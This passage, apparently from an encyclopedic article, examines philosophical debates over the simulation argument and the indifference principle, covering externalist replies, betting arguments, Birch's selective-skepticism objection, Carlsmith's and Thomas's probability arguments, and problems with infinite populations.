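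The same trick works on junk DNA. Take the group made up of carriers who are not Cs and Cs who are not carriers. If 30% of people carry the sequence, about 30% belong to this group as well. Rat belongs to it only if she is not a carrier, so she cannot have a credence of 0.3 both that she is a carrier and that she belongs to the group. She still may not think whatever she likes about her DNA. She should keep the 30% for the sequence, because we know enough about genes to find it incredible that a stretch of DNA with no function makes people more likely to stub their toes while watching baseball.

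So the suman example shows that indifference depends on a belief about how experiences like ours are spread between simulated and unsimulated people, not that indifference fails whenever simulated people differ from us. There is some support for that belief in the case of ancestor-simulations, because their makers would be trying to reproduce lives like ours, but we have much less evidence for other kinds of simulation.

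### Seeing one's own hands

Under externalism about evidence, a person's evidence depends partly on their surroundings, so simulated people could have experiences just like ours and still have different evidence. On one version that Weatherson describes, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one. On another, which he takes from W. V. O. Quine, our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs. Rat's evidence then includes the fact that light is striking her eyes in a certain way. A simulated person has at best simulated eyes, so this evidence would rule out Rat's being simulated, no matter how many simulated people there are.

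Weatherson, writing on Crooked Timber, answers the objection that a simulated person would be just as sure of having eyes. He argues that a material person may be able to tell that she is material, even though a simulated person would wrongly believe the same about herself, because being unable to tell two situations apart can work in only one direction. After four martinis, he can't tell that he is less steady than he was after two, but after two he may still be able to tell that he is fit to walk down a steep flight of steps. In a more extreme case, a rock can't tell its condition from his, but he can tell that he is not a rock.

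Bostrom replied in 2005 that even an externalist should sometimes stop trusting perception (quoted in Carlsmith's 2022 Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*). If nearly everyone is simulated, then illusions about how we are physically implemented are widespread, and seeing two hands is no longer strong evidence on that narrow question. David Chalmers makes a similar point about zoos. Seeing a zebra is normally good evidence of a zebra, but not if you know that most zoos display holograms. Carlsmith adds the example of aliens who put sleeping people's brains into vats. You may ordinarily be confident that your brain is in your skull, but you should be less confident if you learn that the aliens have taken most people's brains.

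These examples will persuade externalists who accept that new information can undermine old evidence. Someone who holds that seeing your hands settles the matter for good can resist them, but must then accept the implausible conclusion that people with intact skulls should ignore the news about the aliens. Carlsmith credits Thomas with the objection that the comparison has a gap, because we have not learned that most people are simulated and may only give the idea some credence. Carlsmith replies that if you would think you were simulated on the supposition that most people are, then most of your credence in such a world should already go to your being simulated, and a good theory of evidence has to allow for this.

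Weatherson concludes that Rat violates no norm of reasoning if she is confident she is human, even while knowing that most people like her are simulated. He doesn't say that she must be confident of this.

### Betting, and Napoleon

Bostrom (2003) also defends indifference with a bet. Suppose everyone knows that almost all people are simulated, and everyone bets on whether they themselves are. Almost all of them will win if they all bet on being simulated, and lose if they all bet against it.

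Bostrom's bet shows which policy produces the most winners, but that policy can be a bad one for someone who has extra evidence. Weatherson imagines that 99.999% of conscious beings feel cold. If everyone bets that they feel cold, nearly everyone wins, but you would be foolish to make that bet if you feel warm. The bet therefore supports indifference only if nobody has evidence about which group they are in, and Weatherson disputes that condition.

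In correspondence with Bostrom, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used Napoleon to make this point. Suppose 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon. If they and the real Napoleon all bet that they are Napoleon, only the real one will win. Yet he need not reduce his credence to one in 10,000 when he hears about the others, because he has different grounds for his belief. An externalist can advise Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and advise the others not to, and nobody who follows this advice will lose.

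Schwitzgebel acknowledged that the two cases differ in important ways. For example, Napoleon can notice that armies obey him. If we remove every such difference, so that each deluded man has exactly the experiences of an emperor, the case becomes that of Dr. Evil and his duplicate, and Napoleon's confidence looks much less reasonable. The externalist's advice also becomes useless, since none of the men can tell which part applies to him. The comparison helps against Bostrom only if our experiences differ from simulated people's in some relevant way, or if externalism is true.

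Bostrom also argued from continuity. If everyone with your observations were simulated, you could deduce that you are. It would be odd if your credence were 0 when 99.9% of them were simulated and jumped to 1 at 100%. He also imagined someone who spends every other day in a simulation without noticing the switches. If she bets every morning that she is outside, she will lose half the time. This is a better case for Bostrom than the crowd of gamblers, because her days are all different and yet nobody would expect the differences to help her bet. But she knows how the days alternate, and we know nothing comparable about simulators.

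### Selective skepticism

Jonathan Birch's objection is that Bostrom trusts science when he estimates the power of future computers and then stops trusting much simpler observations. Birch sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- **Good evidence:** we have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- **Impoverished evidence:** we have no evidence for anything that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have two real, physical hands.
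- **Parity:** our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

Without good evidence about computing, Bostrom cannot show that mature civilizations could run huge numbers of simulations. Unless our evidence is impoverished, he has no reason to base our credence on a bare statistic. The remaining option is to deny parity, which is hard to do because most of us are surer that we have hands than we are of what a planet-sized computer could do.

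Readers of Birch's paper, including the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued, much as Bostrom does in his FAQ, that the conclusion holds whether or not we are simulated. One reader turned this into a proof. Suppose all you know is that *if* you are unsimulated, a fraction *x* of people are simulated. Then either the fraction is *x*, or you are simulated and the fraction is something else. In the first case, the bland principle gives you a credence of *x* in being simulated, and in the second, you are certainly simulated. Your overall credence must therefore be at least *x*.

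Birch answered that this leaves out part of your evidence, namely that the fraction appears to you to be *x*. Such appearances are more likely to be accurate if you are not simulated. A variation on the junk-DNA case from his paper shows why this matters. Suppose that people without the sequence always hear the true percentage of carriers, while carriers hear a figure picked at random from the multiples of 10% from 0% to 90%. You hear 60%. If 60 people in a population of 100 are carriers, all 40 non-carriers hear 60%, but only about 6 carriers do. Given that the figure is true, your credence in being a carrier should therefore be 6/46, or about 13%. You might also be a carrier in a population with a different percentage who heard 60% by chance. If all ten percentages were equally likely to begin with, this possibility raises your overall credence in being a carrier to about 53%, still less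 than 60%.

The example supports Birch. The proof assumed the bland principle, which is false here. It would give 60%, but the right answer is 13%, because carriers hear misleading figures. If they heard the truth as reliably as everyone else, the right answer would be 60%. So Birch's argument works only if simulated people often see misleading physics, and he and his critics disagree about whether they do.

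Birch thinks we have no reason to rule this out. He points out that simulators could make powerful computers seem to exist by simulating one observer who reads about them, which would take far less computing power than simulating the computers themselves. Seeing powerful computers inside a simulation therefore wouldn't show that the computers running it are at least as powerful. The simulators may even enjoy inventing worlds with more generous laws than their own, while having barely enough computing power to run a few of them.

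Bostrom can reply that an ancestor-simulation repeats the simulators' own history, including the work of their physicists, so its inhabitants would be well informed about the physics outside. This reply is reasonable for faithful ancestor-simulations, but if we are simulated, we need a further reason to think our simulation is faithful.

Birch accepts that his objection doesn't apply to exact duplicates. If a simulated person and an unsimulated one have all the same experiences and evidence, they also have the same beliefs about physics, and those beliefs are true for both or false for both. You can then doubt which of them you are without doubting the physics. But if their experiences differ only in the color of bananas, then once you doubt which person you are, you must also doubt what color bananas really are. Ancestor-simulations would involve many such differences. Birch allows that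 most of them wouldn't matter if we knew that simulated and unsimulated people were equally well informed about computing, but he sees no reason to believe that they are.

### A map with you on it

Carlsmith describes a case in which indifference clearly still applies even though the people differ in some ways. You wake in a white room with the number 3 written on your hand. A sign says that God has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, all in rooms like yours, and has given each of them a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat. Nobody else has a 3, so you have no exact duplicate. But if you believe the sign, your credence that you are simulated should be 90%, because the 3 was equally likely to go to any of the ten.

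Suppose a reliable world government announces that it will run a billion simulations, all of squid people with tentacle arms, and that it will never simulate a human. The squid people will think they are living early in their own civilization's history, as we do. If you believe the announcement, you should conclude that almost everyone who seems to live early in their civilization's history is simulated. But you have hands, so you are not one of the squid people. Carlsmith has found that many people see nothing wrong with concluding from this that they are not simulated.

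In another version, the government plans a billion ancestor-simulations of humans. The records will be incomplete, and none of the simulated people will have the same books on their shelves as you. Seeing your books on your shelf seems a weak reason to think you are not simulated, but it has the same form as looking at your hands in the squid case.

Carlsmith explained the problem by comparing a person's beliefs to a map. You start with what you can see, a person in front of a particular set of books, and add the rest of the Earth, its past and its future. In the future you draw a billion simulations and note on each that it contains no such bookshelf. You can still find yourself however many you draw, because only one person on the map sees what you see. The white room is different because you can't tell from the sign who got which number, so the map you draw from it doesn't show whether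 the 3 belongs to a simulated person.

To be unsure whether you are simulated in the bookshelf case, you would have to discard what you were told about the books but still believe that the simulations exist. This is selective skepticism again, since you learned about both from the same announcement. Bostrom's ways of saving computing power raise a similar difficulty in real life. His simulators would represent distant stars only roughly, so if the stars we see are real in full detail, we are probably not in one of his simulations. Our evidence that the stars are real is surely no worse than our evidence that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second.

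A simpler objection is that we know we are not in the simulations we run ourselves, because those would be in our future. This is true, but it doesn't show that nobody else is simulating us. Every civilization that expects to run simulations, including a simulated one, can say the same about its own. The objection is stronger if humans are the only intelligent life that will ever evolve, as the government in Carlsmith's story also announces. Then all the simulated people on your map are in your future, and you can tell yourself apart from them without looking at the bookshelf.

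Carlsmith does not think these objections are necessarily fatal, and one of his own cases shows why relying on small differences is uncomfortable. A scientist in a room is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the experiences of whoever is in the room. Carlsmith would not feel comfortable believing that he was the original if he were in her position. Now suppose the scanner has a fault and cannot copy the random specks of light in her visual field. By the reasoning about the map, she can pick out one speck and be sure that she is the original. Then she finds a note from a student who has repaired the scanner. It is hard to believe that reading it should change her from being nearly certain that she is the original to being nearly certain that she is a copy. Carlsmith therefore prefers a different argument, which starts before any map is drawn and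 compares worlds where the bookshelf is in the original history with worlds where it is in a simulation.

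## From indifference to a probability of being simulated

Under Bostrom's rule, a person's credence that they are simulated should equal the fraction of people who are simulated. Nobody knows that fraction, so calculating a probability also requires estimating how likely it is that most people are simulated. Published answers range from far below 1% to well above 50%.

### Counting the obstacles

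In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among his three propositions. By the bland indifference principle, that gives a credence of about 1/3 in being simulated. He now declines to give a number.

This even split is between theories about how civilizations develop, whereas Elga's indifference is between people in one world. The result depends on how one lists the theories. David Chalmers uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent simulated people like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones, and he names six in *Précis of Reality+*. Civilizations may die out before making simulations, or choose not to make them. Simulated beings may be incapable of intelligence, or of consciousness. Simulators may avoid making conscious beings, or the simulations may need too much computing power. An even split over these six and the possibility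 that none of them holds would give that last possibility a credence of 1/7, or about 14%. Bostrom assumes that some of the six do not hold, and Chalmers calls that choice "fairly arbitrary" in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers puts the probability at "at least 25 percent or so". He prefers to sort the blockers into two groups: either humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated beings will create them. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of getting past each group arrives at a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of getting past both. Indifference enters only at the last step, where, according to the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, one's credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of humanlike beings that one expects to be simulated. A 25% chance that nearly all of them are simulated and a 75% chance that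 nearly none are therefore give a credence of about 25%. Chalmers doesn't hold the number firmly, and says in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* that it is "hard to put a probability onto it".

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the figure is far too high. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replied that even a 10% chance of getting past each group of blockers leaves a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts 10% for the possibility of conscious humanlike simulations. But he puts the chance that anyone would create many billions of simulated people, with all their everyday experiences, well below 1%, so his overall credence must be below 0.1%. He and Chalmers disagree about consciousness, engineering and the motives of simulators, and the indifference principle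 can't settle those disagreements.

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the last step. He has no strong view on whether most beings with his experiences are simulated, but thinks it highly improbable that he is. He gives very little prior credence to being in any scenario where our ordinary empirical methods fail, even if other people in his world are in one. He supports this with the example of Boltzmann brains, which are randomly formed conscious beings. Suppose physics implies that we live on a planet and that there are vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with exactly our experiences. Indifference would make us confident that we are such brains, but then we wouldn't live on a planet, and the physics would be wrong.

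The contradiction disappears if we state the physics impersonally, as the claim that some people live on a planet and many brains have the same experiences as they do. This claim could be true whether we are the people or the brains. Schwarz can still say that we should give little credence to being one of the brains, but he then has to reject Elga's principle even for exact duplicates. He admits that his argument begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, and thinks one shouldn't try to argue with a skeptic only from premises the skeptic accepts.

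### Starting from priors

Carlsmith looks for a constraint that holds before you know anything about your own life. In his story, a guardian angel named Bertha visits you before you are born. She describes a world with one original 21st century and nine simulated ones, all with the same number of people. She then shows you a photograph of a bookshelf that someone in this world will own, and asks whether it is more likely to be in the original century or in the first simulation. Nothing about the books favors either one, or any of the other eight simulations. There are therefore ten equally likely ways for the world to be, and the owner is unsimulated in only one of them.

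Finding, once you are born, that the bookshelf is yours doesn't favor any of the ten possibilities, because the bookshelf exists in all of them. You must therefore give nine times as much credence to owning it in a simulation as to owning it in the original century. With a million simulations, the ratio would be a million to one. You may still doubt that anyone runs simulations, but you can't be confident both that there are a great many and that you are outside them.

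The argument avoids the selective skepticism that Birch objected to, because nobody has to forget what they know about the bookshelf. It also works for the squid people, if a world where humans simulate squid is about as likely as one where some other animal simulates humans who expect to simulate squid. The likelihoods needn't be equal. If each world with you in a simulation is a tenth as likely as the world with you outside, but there are 1,000 simulations you could be in, you should still think you are 100 times more likely to be simulated than not.

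Elga's principle doesn't imply this result, because each of Bertha's ten worlds contains only one person with your experiences. Carlsmith needs a further assumption about how to divide credence between worlds, and he applies it only to worlds with a similar structure. A world that consists of a single deluded mind has a very different structure from one with stars and planets, so you can still think it much less likely. In his thesis, Carlsmith concludes that the better arguments are those that don't depend on empirical assumptions, such as assumptions about the power of future computers.

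He is still wary of them, partly because whether two worlds are similar depends on how one describes them. A well-known example of this problem is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If you are indifferent between side lengths, the probability that the next cube's side is less than half a foot is 1/2. But you could equally well be indifferent between the areas of a face, which gives 1/4, or between volumes, which gives 1/8. Bostrom says his principle is immune to such paradoxes because it applies only to the question of which observer you are. Carlsmith's argument involves comparing different worlds, so it is not immune. Suppose a civilization simulates only people who are happier than its own members. To judge whether someone as happy as you is more likely to be a simulator or simulated, you would need some idea of how happy people generally are.

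Carlsmith's other worry is that large numbers of simulated people can overwhelm any evidence. In one possible world, science shows that simulations require far too many resources, everyone on Earth abhors them, and an asteroid is about to kill us all. In another, an advanced civilization simulates a trillion trillion planets where everything looks just like that. Unless you think the second world is more than a trillion trillion times less likely than the first, the same reasoning implies that you are probably on one of the simulated planets. Bostrom's estimates of computing power would then seem unnecessary. Comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people, as Bertha did, blocks this conclusion, but Carlsmith suspects that the restriction hides a real problem.

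### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas also reaches a very high probability, but he starts from ordinary evidence. If we are simulated, we may learn little about the outside world from that evidence, so he asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should expect if we are unsimulated. He counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

Suppose that, if I am not simulated, there is a 1% chance that there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and a 99% chance that there are no simulated people. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. Thomas proves that the odds that I am simulated must then be at least 10,000 to 1. Let *N* be my credence that I am unsimulated. I give 0.01*N* to being an unsimulated person in a world with many simulations. Simulated people are a million times as numerous in such a world, so I must give a million times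 as much credence, or 10,000*N*, to being one of them. My total credence that I am simulated is therefore at least 10,000*N*.

If 1% is instead my overall credence in the high ratio, without assuming that I am unsimulated, then my credence that I am simulated is only just under 1%, because the other 99% goes to a world without simulations. The table compares the two cases.

| | 1% chance of many simulations if I am unsimulated | 1% chance of many simulations overall |
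|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 0.0099% | 99% |
| Many simulations, and I am unsimulated | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Many simulations, and I am simulated | 99.99% | about 1% |

In both columns, if the world contains many simulations, I am a million times more likely to be simulated than not. The left-hand column keeps the two unsimulated possibilities in the ratio 99 to 1, which makes the probability that I am simulated very high. The right-hand column fixes that probability at about 1%, which makes the probability that I am unsimulated in a world with many simulations very low. Anyone who accepts the right-hand column must think that, if we are unsimulated, the chance of many simulations is only about one in 100 million.

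Carlsmith objects that Thomas gives us no reason to keep the proportion of 99 to 1. Someone who has never doubted that they are unsimulated has no need to distinguish the two kinds of 1%. When they accept indifference, they have to change something, and they could just as well give up the idea that they might be unsimulated in a world full of simulations. Carlsmith agrees with Thomas that we must either give up that idea or conclude that we are simulated. But he finds it harder to believe that we are simulated, especially in cases like the approaching asteroid, where even a minute chance of enough simulations would make us almost certain of it.

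Carlsmith acknowledges a drawback of his alternative. Suppose engineers and historians, assuming that we are not simulated, estimate a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million simulations. On his view, we should lower that estimate to one in 100 million, even if we find no fault in their engineering or history.

The dispute is about how to divide credence between worlds with different numbers of people, which Elga's principle doesn't settle. Suppose we initially give the world with many simulations a credence of 1%. If we divide that 1% equally among its inhabitants, its unsimulated people get only a millionth of it, as in the right-hand column. If we instead weight each world by its population, these unsimulated people keep their full share relative to the people in the world without simulations, as in the left-hand column. Thomas doesn't argue for such a weighting. He treats the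 expected ratio as an empirical estimate, which is most convincing if the 1% is an objective chance, like the chance that a coin our descendants have yet to toss will land heads. But if the 1% only expresses our ignorance about what kind of world we live in, Carlsmith's revision is reasonable.

### Unusual lives

Facts about one's own life might also be evidence. Elga's one-page handout *Why Neo was too confident that he had escaped the Matrix* (2003) discusses the hero of the film *The Matrix*. Neo is a computer programmer until he swallows a red pill and wakes up on a hovercraft among rebels, who tell him that his old life was a simulation. Neo believes them, but Elga points out that other explanations fit his experiences just as well. Perhaps his old life was real and the pill put him into a simulation of life as a rebel, or perhaps he has been in a simulation all along.

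Neo has evidence for these alternatives, because he turns out to be "The One", a savior with special powers. This would be very unlikely if he had escaped to the real world, but much more likely in a simulation that gives him a special role. Suppose he starts out thinking that escape and a lifelong simulation are equally likely, and that his chance of being The One is one in a million if he escaped and one in ten if he didn't. The odds that he is still in a simulation are then 100,000 to 1. This argument compares how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, without counting observers or using the indifference principle.

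By similar reasoning, some people think that a famous person, such as a president, has extra reason to suspect he is in a simulation. Carlsmith doubts this. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines, and supposes that unless something prevents it (a "sim blocker"), our descendants will run a vast number of simulations of the whole of history and many more of Trump's life alone. If each man is 60% confident that there is a sim blocker, each should give almost all of the remaining 40% to being simulated. The extra simulations of Trump make him even less likely to be the original in a world full of simulations, but the janitor's credence in that possibility was already close to zero.

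This shows that indifference gives the president no extra reason to think he is simulated, but he could still use Elga's kind of argument. He would have to show that his career is more probable if simulations exist than if they don't, which depends on how often simulators build worlds around people like him. Neo is in a better position to make this comparison because he already has strong evidence that something is wrong with his world.

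An ordinary life is only weak evidence against being simulated. Thomas points out that a dull person may live in a simulation of a whole world that its makers run for the sake of more interesting people. Chalmers calculates that even if there were a million times as many one-person simulations as simulations with billions of people, the large ones would still contain about a thousand times as many people, most of them with ordinary lives. He regards all of this as tentative, so he stops short of giving one-person simulations only a thousandth of his credence in being simulated.

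### Running simulations ourselves

Bostrom regards the discovery that we are about to run ancestor-simulations as strong evidence that we are in one, because it would show that civilizations like ours can survive long enough to run them and want to. Thomas denies that this discovery must raise the probability that we are simulated. Suppose that unsimulated people run 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of these run 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99% of the worlds are then simulated and contain no simulations themselves. Finding simulations in your own world could therefore be evidence that you are unsimulated.

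Suppose all the worlds have equal populations and you know how they are arranged, but not which one you are in. There are 10,100 simulated worlds and one unsimulated one, so the odds that you are simulated are 10,100 to 1. If you then discover that people in your world run simulations, you can rule out the 10,000 worlds at the bottom. That leaves 100 simulated worlds and the unsimulated one, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

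In this example you knew from the start that there were simulations. If you had instead started with a credence of one half that there were none anywhere, the odds that you were simulated would have been about even, and the discovery would have raised them to 100 to 1. Bostrom's claim is therefore right in some cases, but it requires that a fair number of simulated civilizations run simulations of their own. If simulators always prevented this to save computing power, the same discovery would prove that you are not simulated.

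Chalmers imagines that you press a red button and create a trillion simulated people, each of whom has the experience of pressing a green one. You know you are not one of them, because your button is red. But for all you know, an unsimulated person pressed a green button and created a trillion people who see red, and you are one of them. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* explain that you may have little reason to think that the people with red buttons are the unsimulated ones. Bertha's argument is the same, but with a bookshelf instead of a button. If the people you create instead have exactly your experiences, Elga's principle applies directly, and you are in Dr. Evil's position.

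### Infinitely many copies

All these calculations assume that the number of people is finite. Weatherson shows what can go wrong otherwise with the case of Morgan, who has as many duplicates as there are whole numbers. If she gives the same positive credence, however small, to being each of them, the total for a large enough group will exceed 1. She must therefore give each a credence of zero. But she is certain that she is one of them, and zeros never add up to 1. Equal credences thus violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, even when the parts form an infinite list.

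Giving up this rule, as some philosophers are willing to do, leads to strange results. Suppose every duplicate has a whole number on each hand, and each possible pair of numbers occurs exactly once. Morgan looks at her left hand and sees a 7. Among the duplicates with a 7 on the left, only seven have a number from 1 to 7 on the right, and infinitely many have a higher one. She should therefore be certain that the number on her right hand is higher. She would conclude the same whatever number she saw, so it seems she could have been certain before looking. But the same reasoning, starting from her right hand, would make her just as certain that the number on her left hand is higher.

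Bostrom's rule has a further problem, because the simulated fraction has no definite value if there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones. Listing everyone by alternating simulated and unsimulated people suggests that half are simulated, while listing two simulated people for each unsimulated one suggests two-thirds, and both lists eventually include everybody. Thomas avoids the problem by assuming that the number of people he counts is finite. Bostrom and Chalmers suggest taking the fraction within a region of space and seeing what value it approaches as the region grows. This gives an answer only if the fraction approaches a single value, and one would still have to explain why position in space is the right way to order people who may differ in no other respect. Cosmologists face the same unsolved problem when they ask what a typical observer in an infinite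 universe would see.
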